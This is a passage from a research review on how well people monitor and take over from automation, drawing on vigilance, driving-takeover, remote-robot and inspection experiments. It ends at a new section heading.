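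Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, want more certainty before reporting one, or stop looking. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decline to growing caution and limits the loss of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as finding faint signals in a fast stream. The 2025 history casts more doubt on the loss of sensitivity. In many experiments people raise so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and when someone looks away or daydreams, the results look like a combination of caution and lost sensitivity.

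For drivers, the remedy depends on the cause. A driver who has only become cautious about taking over could learn to step in at the first doubt, though this would lead to more needless takeovers. Learning this wouldn't help a driver who isn't looking.

People also detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, and those who train on common signals keep some of the advantage when signals later become rare. This is a reason to include many failures in a training session, since carmakers can't make cars fail more often on the road to improve detection.

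### Complacency about a machine that usually works

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a gauge drifted from its normal position. When the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but also asked them to concentrate on the other two jobs.

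For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. All had detected faults well during practice, when they did everything by hand. Participants with alternating software soon caught most of the faults it missed, and were above 80% after the first 40 minutes. Detection stayed low among those with constant software. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-software group improved but still detected fewer faults than the alternating-software group.

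This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. People whose software missed seven of every sixteen faults had good reason to check it.

To the researchers' surprise, people using the more reliable of the two constant-reliability versions of the software detected about as many of its misses as people using the less reliable one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people watch a better machine less closely. People seem to have become complacent because the software's reliability never changed. But the comparison used only part of a group of 24, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and both versions failed far more often than any car on sale could. The suggestion that people would be complacent about software that is right 99% of the time was an extrapolation.

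*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. When people had to handle a joystick and fuel as well as watch the gauges, whether the software's reliability was constant or changing began to affect how well they caught its misses after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only job, they caught the misses very efficiently in both cases. People could evidently still see a drifting gauge, but when they had the other tasks, they attended to the joystick and the fuel, as the experimenters had asked.

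This result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since his watchers had only one job and still got worse. The frequency of signals doesn't explain the difference, because his pointer skipped 36 times an hour and the software in the 1992 experiment left 12 to 42 faults an hour for the participant. Session length may explain part of it, since the gauge-watchers worked in half-hour sessions. The length of each signal probably matters too. A skip was over in a moment, but a gauge stayed out of place for up to ten seconds, so a person could glance away and still catch it. In this respect, a car drifting slowly out of its lane is like the gauge, while a sudden swerve is more like the skip.

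### Losing track of the situation

A driver who notices a failure still has to decide what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task in which people used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Their loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program worked. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. For example, someone who watches a program work out a route may be less likely to remember the reason for each turn than someone who works it out themselves.

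Short periods of automation may do little harm. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do all three simulator jobs by hand for ten minutes, let software take over one of them for ten minutes, and then do everything by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times, while six others had no automation. Performance after the automated period was not significantly worse than before it. But the participants supervised the software loosely, later reporting only half of its small steering errors and a quarter of its small fuel-management errors.

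Several laboratories have directly compared different amounts of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of these experiments in an analysis they later described in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The degree of automation (DOA) is higher when a machine does more of a task, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering information. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

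Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation had failed and people had to do the task by hand (nine experiments). For situation awareness it was −0.29 (11 experiments), though results differed widely between experiments.

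The pattern was much stronger in six experiments in which automation crossed the boundary from analysing information to choosing an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is uncertain, but it looks alarming for cars that steer themselves, which are well beyond that boundary.

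Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of these 18 studies were experiments on students doing simple tasks. Only four tested anyone other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only an experiment with air traffic controllers measured what happened when people returned to manual work, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

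*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and their performance during failures did not get worse.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The crews dealt with a faulty valve in the plant while the software that guided them through their procedures kept working, and there was no reason to expect working software to make the valve harder to deal with. The measure of awareness is also questionable, because it tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The experiment didn't measure routine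 performance, it may have had too few crews to detect an effect, and the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that their doubts about complex workplaces stood.

Both sides have a point, because we can learn little from the nuclear experiment about taking over from a machine that has gone wrong, or from the student experiments about licensed crews. Car owners fall between the students and the crews. Most have years of practice at driving but almost none at supervising a car, which makes them like the students in that respect.

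### A takeover trial, step by step

Driving researchers usually test takeovers in a simulator. The participant switches on the automation, which keeps the car in its lane at motorway speed, and after a few minutes starts doing something else, such as reading or playing a game on a tablet. Then a broken-down car appears ahead and the system issues a takeover request, typically a beep with a symbol on the dashboard. Cameras and sensors record when the driver's eyes return to the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first brakes or steers firmly enough to count as deliberate. To judge the quality of the manoeuvre, the experimenter examines how hard the driver braked, how close the car came to the obstacle, and whether it left its lane or hit anything.

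A driver's measured takeover time can depend on whether the experimenter stops the clock at the first touch of the wheel or at the first deliberate action. The driver may not have understood the situation at either point. For example, a driver can grab the wheel within a second and then swerve into a lane without checking whether it is empty.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments. Takeover time averaged a little under three seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. Drivers were faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

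Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread between drivers. Holding a phone therefore delays the slowest drivers more than the average driver, and the slowest drivers are the most likely to exceed the time budget.

Because urgency affects how quickly drivers take over, many of these times reflect what drivers chose to do rather than the fastest they could manage. In a simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control without any pressure, when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Their times were longer and varied more when they had been busy with something else.

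In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the manoeuvre worse. A short takeover time can therefore indicate a hurried driver as well as an attentive one.

These trials mostly concern cars that allow the driver to look away. The evidence on attention is less consistent for partial automation, where the driver has to supervise throughout. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings conflicted. Some researchers had found many more glances away from the road when the system was on. Some had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in ordinary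 driving.

### When no request comes

In a silent failure, the driver gets no takeover request and must notice the problem unaided, so the takeover times above don't show how long the response takes. The 1992 gauge experiment is a closer parallel because the green light stayed on whenever the software missed a fault.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested silent failures with real cars on a test track. Each driver supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from a lead vehicle reliably for 30 minutes. The lead vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it.

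The most likely explanation for these collisions is that the drivers saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. Ordinary inattention can't explain the collisions, because the car's reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers had also been told explicitly what the system could not do. In the takeover formula, the chance of noticing an error in time depends on what the driver believes about the car as well as on where the driver is looking.

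A driver who believes the car will cope also has no obvious moment to stop believing it. An automated car may brake later for a stationary vehicle than a careful driver would and still stop safely. The supervising driver has to wait long enough to see whether the car will brake, while leaving enough time to brake if it doesn't. A driver who doesn't wait will often take over needlessly.

### What has helped, and how much

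Gaze monitoring and reminders are the most direct remedy for a driver who looks away. They worked as designed on the test track, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. They remove one cause of late takeovers without correcting the driver's mistaken expectation.

Another approach is to show drivers what the car is doing and why. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments on displays of this kind, 17 of which were kept from 1,714 search results. More than half were military, mostly about drones and ground troops, and two concerned automated vehicles. One car interface showed when automated driving was available, what the car had detected, and why it had made a particular manoeuvre. Across the 17 experiments, the displays tended to improve awareness and performance without adding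 to mental workload. The review limits that conclusion to people who respond to a machine's proposals or actively supervise it. It excludes people who only monitor, which is what a driver on a quiet road does most of the time.

A display can also show the car's estimate of how well it can drive itself. Helldin and colleagues tested such a gauge in a driving simulator in 2013, as conditions got worse. Drivers who saw the gauge took over faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the gauge to know when to look back. That trade-off is worthwhile if the gauge is right. But if the car mistakes a lorry for open sky, the gauge may still read high while the driver is looking elsewhere.

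The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research for the United States Air Force, identifies a similar weakness in all displays that show people what a system is doing. They help only once people are paying attention, and people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. The committee called for further research on how to alert people to situations a system cannot handle and how to rebuild their awareness quickly afterwards.

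A warning that people can hear or feel helps with part of this problem because it reaches a driver who is looking at a phone. Zhang and colleagues' results support using sound or vibration in takeover requests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a similar advantage for signals that people can both see and hear at once. A mild alert before the urgent one would give the driver time to look up before having to act. How much time depends on how early the car detects the trouble, and in a silent failure the car gives no warning at all.

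Regular spells of manual control, which Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, have the broadest support. The National Academies cite experiments on various tasks, many from aviation, in which such spells reduced workload, kept people more engaged, improved performance and preserved skills. In a car, the system would hand back control at quiet moments when the driver doesn't need to take it. Drivers buy these systems largely to avoid driving, so they might switch off a system that did this often. Each handover also carries some risk.

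The changing software in the 1992 experiment improved monitoring more clearly than most of these remedies, but nobody would install it, because it kept people alert by failing more often for ten minutes at a time. It might be safer to have drivers practice responding to failures in a simulator or in harmless exercises. This would also apply the finding that training on frequent signals carries over to rare ones. But those vigilance experiments tested people in another laboratory session after the training, and drivers would need the benefit to last for months.

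### What a simulator leaves out

Because a simulator crash can't hurt them, participants may take risks they would avoid on a road. Or they may watch more closely than usual because an experimenter is recording them. Real danger would presumably make people more careful, though the wartime radar operators over the Bay of Biscay still missed submarines. Test tracks are somewhat more realistic, but drivers there also know they are in an experiment.

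The difference in how often failures occur is easier to judge. Even the better constant software in the 1992 experiment missed twelve faults an hour, while an owner may drive an automated car to work for months before it makes one serious mistake. Since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, laboratory detection rates are probably too high for such a driver. Nobody knows by how much, because an experiment with failures that rare would need months of driving from each participant to collect a single observation.

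Drivers also form habits over the same months. In most trials, people use the automation for less than a day, and many have never used it before. A driver whose car has handled the same motorway exit two hundred times has stronger grounds for trusting it there than any participant in the test-track study, and may react later if it fails. Researchers can study such drivers through road records and crash investigations, but with far less control over the circumstances.

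Researchers also stage several takeovers per participant to get more data, and people become faster with practice. Averaging all the takeovers therefore makes drivers look quicker than they would be without warning. The first takeover of the session is a better estimate of how drivers would respond on the road, where a driver who meets a serious failure is probably meeting one for the first time.

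## Studies of operators who take over telepresence and other remote robots

In telepresence, a person sees and acts in another place through a robot. Unlike a driver sitting in an automated car, this person has to take over through cameras, a screen and a network connection. For example, a doctor could visit patients in a distant hospital through a wheeled robot that drives itself along the corridors, and start steering when it gets stuck behind a trolley. Barua, Sau and Roychoudhury (2022), in *A Perspective on Robotic Telepresence and Teleoperation using Cognition*, describe robots whose users switch between manual and automatic modes as needed. Other remote operators do similar work but don't use the robot to meet people. *Attune* (2026), a paper on operators' attention, mentions people who monitor sidewalk delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and robots in places too dangerous for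 humans.

### Why taking over from a distance is harder

Unlike a driver, a remote operator sees only what the robot's cameras capture, and distances are hard to judge on a screen. Barua and colleagues give the example of an operator who misjudges how far away a person is and steers the robot into them.

Signals also take time to travel. If a second passes between a command and its visible effect, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before the operator sees it respond. In the experiment reported in *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people operated robots 10,000 kilometres away with an average delay of about one second, and found them less responsive than local robots. The delay sometimes grew during a session, and operators can't easily learn to allow for a delay that keeps changing.

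Published delays can be shorter than those the operator experiences. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) reports a median of about 9 milliseconds for a command to reach the robot and an acknowledgment to come back. That figure excludes video delay, which the experimenters didn't measure.

A driver also feels the car brake, slide or hit a kerb. Unless the controls reproduce these forces, a remote operator has to infer what the car is doing from the video, which may show a spinning wheel too late or not at all.

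Finally, the operator may join a scene already under way. A doctor who starts steering in a hospital corridor may not know that a nurse has just asked everyone to keep one side clear. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes an interface for supervising drones, allows five seconds after a collision warning or the loss of the GPS signal for regaining situation awareness, plus about 33 seconds of manual control. A crowded ward would probably take longer to understand than a drone's surroundings.

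### Deciding when to step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how people decide that a remote robot needs help. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels by itself. They had a 3D map, camera images and status messages, and could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The robot got stuck somewhere in every tunnel. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, so any differences in when they did so came from the participants.

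The 11 novices stepped in earliest. The 11 participants with intermediate experience and the five experienced ones waited until closer to the reference point, when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, apparently because they expected it to free itself. Some of the novices' takeovers were probably needless, but waiting carries little risk in a tunnel, where a stuck robot only loses time. An operator who is used to waiting could step in too late when a robot is rolling towards a staircase.

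The statistical test treated the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. Because the robot failed in every tunnel, the experiment provides little evidence about operators who wait hours before anything goes wrong.

### Steering a wire through a model of a patient's arteries

Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, compared several ways of sharing control over one remote task. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, a specialist can remove it, starting by threading a thin guidewire through the arteries from the groin. These specialists are scarce, and a robot that moves the wire could let them treat patients in other hospitals. The experiment used a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries. Participants had four minutes to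 guide the wire from the arch of the aorta, near the heart, to one of two arteries in the neck, watching it on live X-ray video.

Ten of the 13 participants were specialists in these procedures, one was a resident in general interventional radiology, and two were medical students. They sat in the room next to the robot and used a hand control to push and rotate the wire. An AI trained entirely in simulation could make the same movements. It received the positions of the wire's tip and the target but no map of the arteries.

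In the two copilot modes, the AI did all the steering over part of the route. In one mode, that part was fixed in advance. In the other, participants chose when to delegate, holding down a red button whenever they wanted the AI to navigate and releasing it to take back control.

| Mode | Who moved the wire | Runs that reached the target | Median usability rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Participant, beside the model | 100% | Not rated |
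| Direct robot control | Participant, through the robot | 95% | 75.0 |
| AI advice | Participant, with suggestions on screen | 92–97% | 57.5 |
| AI pushes | AI pushed, participant rotated | 38% | 50.0 |
| AI rotates | AI rotated, participant pushed | 92–97% | 72.5 |
| Copilot, preset section | AI on a fixed part of the route, participant elsewhere | 92% | 77.5 (both copilot modes) |
| Copilot, operator-chosen sections | AI while the participant held the button | 97% | 77.5 (both copilot modes) |
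| AI alone | AI | 23% | Not rated |

In successful runs, the median time was 29.5 seconds by hand, 64.4 under direct robot control, 72.2 in the copilot modes and 85.2 when the AI rotated the wire. The AI alone took 59.5 seconds, but this leaves out the 77% of runs in which it failed. None of the shared modes differed significantly from direct robot control in time or number of wrong turns.

The 11 participants with a background in interventional radiology rated their workload on five-point scales. Ratings were lowest overall for the copilot modes and highest for the mode in which the AI pushed the wire, which averaged 3.7 for effort, but no difference between any two modes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eight of the 11 liked working by hand best, and two preferred the copilot.

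Operator-chosen delegation had a slightly higher success rate than direct robot control, although it used an AI that usually failed by itself. If participants divided their copilot runs evenly between the two versions, the 97% success rate represents 38 successes in 39 runs, and one more failure would have lowered it to 95%. This difference is too small to count as complementarity. The result does suggest that clinicians can use a poor AI without doing worse if they decide when to use it. But a clinician who hardly touched the button would also have succeeded about 95% of the time, so we can't tell from the success rate how much the AI contributed.

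The records of when participants pressed the button are more informative. Participants most often started the AI at the beginning of the route and near a difficult fork, frequently after failing to get past the fork themselves. They stopped it in more varied places, apparently when it had entered the wrong artery. This is a monitor-and-takeover sequence without most of the usual difficulties. Unlike a driver on a motorway, the operator had often been steering moments earlier, was watching the wire, only had to let go of a button, and had time to think because the wire stays where it is when nobody moves it.

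Splitting the pushing and turning of the wire between the participant and the AI worked better when the participant pushed, because they could slow down or stop before a fork. When the AI pushed, it could advance the wire before the participant had finished turning it, and in the failed runs it trapped the wire in a wrong branch.

The advice mode was unpopular for a different reason. Dials beside the X-ray picture showed which way the AI would push and turn the wire at that moment. Participants found these quickly changing suggestions hard to follow while steering, and several seemed to stop relying on them. Fischer and colleagues suggest that a display of the intended route would be easier to use.

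Everyone worked by hand last, after practising on the model in the other modes, and that practice may explain part of the method's lead. The model also had no blood flow and reproduced only one patient's anatomy. The AI's success rate fell from 81% in simulation to 23% in this model, and could fall further in a living patient, where a wrong movement of the wire can perforate an artery.

### Robots that request help after a failure

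An operator who has to watch the whole task can't do anything else. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that needs a person only after a failure. Two robots had 25 minutes to clear six pieces of trash from a mock home. One picked up the trash with its arm, and the other carried it away. A large language model, a type of AI that generates text, planned the robots' actions. After a failed search or grasp, it could send the operator a request in words. The operator then controlled the robot remotely, dealt with the problem, and reported what had happened so that the model could revise its plan.

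Twelve people took part, 11 of them students. They collected an average of 2.7 pieces of trash when they controlled the robots throughout, and 1.6 when they helped only on request. Without help the robots collected nothing, often because they kept searching for an object that the arm had dropped. Help on request nearly matched full control for the three easy pieces (1.0 against 1.2) but not for the three difficult ones, such as crumpled paper (0.66 against 1.5). This was partly because operators sometimes answered a request with written instructions when they needed to take control, and partly because they made the robots collide while putting trash in the box.

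With so few participants, neither the gap between full control and help on request nor the difference in overall workload was statistically significant. Everyone also did the full-control condition first, so they started the second with almost an hour's experience of steering the robots, which may have narrowed the gap.

The experimenters told operators not to step in without a request, so nobody could correct a failure that the system had missed. In *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021), the robot requests help when a measure of its confidence drops, but the supervisor can also intervene at any time, for instance when a laser scanner has failed to detect a transparent obstacle. On automated jigsaw puzzles, this combination produced better results than full autonomy or requests alone. Jiang and colleagues also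 recommend using both. However, the supervisor then has to keep watching and loses much of the free time that requests were supposed to provide.

### Two people judging the same robots

*Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to parallel execution with selection, but both decision-makers were human. Each of 100 online participants did 100 trials. In each trial, they drove two simulated robots towards a narrow gap, spending six seconds on each robot. One robot responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after a longer delay of up to 150. Participants chose the more responsive robot and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers kept the data of 80 participants and paired their answers by computer afterwards, so the members of a pair never communicated. When a pair disagreed, a fixed rule selected the more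 confident answer.

When two people disagree about this, exactly one of them is right, so the rule's success rate is the q of the earlier formula. On average, it was higher than that of the pair's better member. The advantage shrank as the members' skills diverged, and when their overall success rates differed by more than eight percentage points, it was better to follow the more skilled person. The rule also did worse than the better member when both people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 80 participants formed 3,160 pairs, so each person's answers were counted many times, which makes the reported significance levels too optimistic.

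An AI and a person may differ in skill by far more than eight points, and an AI's 90% confidence may not mean the same as a person's 4 out of 4. Nguyen and colleagues plan to test human-AI pairs. So far, the experiment supports choosing the more confident answer only between people of similar ability, and only for a judgment about robots, since nobody had to choose between two ways of steering one.

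### How many robots one person can supervise

If robots need help only occasionally, one person can supervise several. The usual estimate is called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

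fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works unattended for 9 minutes and needs 1 minute of help, fan-out is 10, because the operator can help nine other robots while the first one works. If the operator needs another 30 seconds to find out what has happened, interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 7.

One person can keep ten robots going only if they need help in perfect rotation. If they instead need help at random, and some problems take longer to fix than others, robots have to queue. Under standard queueing assumptions (exponentially distributed working and help times), each robot waits about two minutes on average for its one minute of help, and only seven or eight of the ten are working at any moment, instead of nine. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) likewise reports that, in a study of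 remote operators for automated vehicles, the wait per request grew as requests increased.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed on four tasks, and estimated that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper notes that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Whether a wait matters depends on the time budget. A robot holding a test tube can usually stop and wait, but a drone with a nearly empty battery can't. At the low end of the range, the operator would also be idle for more than 90% of a shift, which would make it hard to stay alert.

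Measured limits on how many robots one person can usefully supervise vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that could not. Supervising several robots can also reduce the quality of the help. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guiding four robots at once took at most 25 minutes for 20 scenes, compared with up to 100 minutes one at a time, but the robots succeeded slightly less often.

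### Home robots sold with a remote operator

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO works on its own by default. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who steers it with a virtual-reality headset while the robot's AI learns from the work.

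When The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO that month, an operator controlled everything it did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even so, in one of the first press trials described by SMARTmania, the robot needed more than a minute to fetch water from a fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said NEO will do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported in July 2026 that NEO had capable new hands but still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

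1X told customers about the operators from the start, but according to SMARTmania, Elon Musk did not mention on stage in October 2024 that people were partly controlling the Tesla robots serving drinks to his guests. 1X promises that an operator can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and let them in, and that lights at the robot's ears change color while a person is in control. Software is supposed to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms as off limits. These protections have limits, because blurring people does not hide letters on the table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

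Customers received less consistent information about their data. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask early customers to let operators see inside their homes so that it could collect training data, and Ynetnews' *NEO* described this as a condition of purchase. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's published answers to customers, which say that they can always opt out of helping to improve the robot. Both accounts may be partly true, since an owner can refuse to let 1X train its AI on the pictures, but an operator has to see a room to tidy it.

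A booked session avoids the worst problems of a sudden takeover, because the operator knows the chore and the starting time in advance. Booking doesn't help when NEO makes a mistake while working alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that operators connect only on request. Between sessions, the owner therefore has to monitor the robot, which takes up time it was presumably bought to save.

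## Experiments on inspecting after a machine and inspecting separately

A factory inspector avoids most of the remote operator's difficulties. A circuit board stays still, the inspector sees it directly, and there is usually time for a second look. But the inspector still has to search the board carefully, which can seem pointless when a reliable machine has already searched it.

### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

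In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people search less well when a machine has searched first. They recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42. Each student spent about 90 minutes searching the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block.

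Some students worked alone. The others received boards on which the experimenters had already marked defects in red, presented as a robot's findings. These students had to add any defects the marks had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot, an industrial arm holding a webcam, did not inspect any boards. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks but only 19 of the 24 in the last, so the robot seemed to find 94.8% overall. The students who worked alone also watched the robot, but the experimenters told them that it was inspecting other boards.

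Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board the student uncovered and how long the search took.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, overlooking 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, overlooking 34%. But the two groups searched in much the same way. Both uncovered roughly 90% of the image area and sped up from about 19 seconds per board in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Both also reported that they had tried hard, felt responsible for the task and done it well.

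The evidence is fairly thin because there were only five missed defects per student. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, which is a reason to use a one-sided test, but they also called for a replication with more people.

Inspecting after the robot was still worthwhile. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of 24 defects, and its partners raised the total to about 22.3, assuming they left its correct marks in place. If they had searched as well as the students working alone, the total would have been about 23.2.

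### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered, so they looked at defects without noticing them. They cite a 2012 experiment in which people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have revealed an error, overlooked the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. Researchers have seen something similar in airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

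This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure attention. There was no eye tracking, so the position of the square shows only what a student could have seen, not where the student was looking. The statistical comparisons of area and time also left out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. Average search times looked similar in that block too, but the researchers did not test for a difference.

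Other explanations fit equally well. A student may have noticed a faint scratch, seen that the robot had not marked it, and decided that it didn't count. That would be a change in judgment rather than attention. The groups also differed in how much practice they had at finding defects. By the last block, the students working alone had found nearly 60, while the robot's partners had gone through 240 boards with no unmarked defects. The partners had little reason to expect any, and people often miss things they rarely find.

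### Two inspectors, with the first result hidden or shown

The students who worked alone believed that nobody else was inspecting their boards, whereas in parallel execution people know that the machine is doing the same work. When people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone, psychologists call it social loafing.

Cymek (2024) studied inspection by pairs of people in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 images that resembled mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise, and had to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E, with nine Es in each block of 80. A coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure. Some worked alone, and others were the first or second inspector in a pair.

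In one experiment, with 60 participants in the analysis, the second inspector never saw the first inspector's marks. In the other, with 57, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a partner but, again, had been prepared in advance. The imaginary partner marked every target in the first three blocks and none in the last. Cymek made the partner highly reliable because people are more likely to loaf when a teammate performs well.

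| Who inspected | Marks hidden: targets found per block, out of 9 | Marks shown: targets found in the last block, out of 9 | Marks shown: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 |

With the marks hidden, neither inspector loafed. They spent about as long on each image as people working alone, searched about as much of it, and found slightly more targets, though the difference was not significant. The experimenters had told them that only the pair's joint result would count, which should have encouraged loafing.

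When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent significantly less time per image than the first inspectors did. But they weren't significantly faster than people working alone, and they didn't find significantly fewer targets. First and second inspectors differed in speed partly because first inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their marks, took longer than people working alone, although that difference narrowly missed significance. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 over the whole experiment compared with 1.58 for people working alone.

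The pairs' combined performance was almost the same in the two experiments: they found 71% of the targets with the marks hidden and, in the last block, 67% with the marks shown. This is weaker support for hiding the first result than the circuit-board experiment might lead one to expect. The way the partner failed may partly explain the difference. Second inspectors uncovered slightly more of each image in the last block, perhaps because they noticed that the marks had stopped. The robot missed five defects but kept marking most of them, so its partners had less reason to become suspicious.

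### When effort drops

Effort fell much more in two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the results of a highly reliable partner checked far less than people working alone and found fewer faulty batches. They didn't put the saved effort into the other tasks. When the partner's results were hidden, neither inspector checked less. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why these experiments found loafing and the letter search did not, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

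People also seem to respond more to the errors they see a partner make than to the partner's reputation. In a 1997 experiment on checking documents, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when the first person was less reliable. In a simulated search for flaws in copper parts, telling second inspectors that their partner was very experienced made no difference, probably because they could see that this partner found only 66% of the flaws.

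Assigning two people to watch the same machine may not help much either. In a 2018 experiment in a simulated chemical plant, participants could check an automated system's decisions. Members of two-person teams each checked so many fewer decisions than people working alone that a team's total was not significantly higher than one person's.

### What carries over to an AI partner

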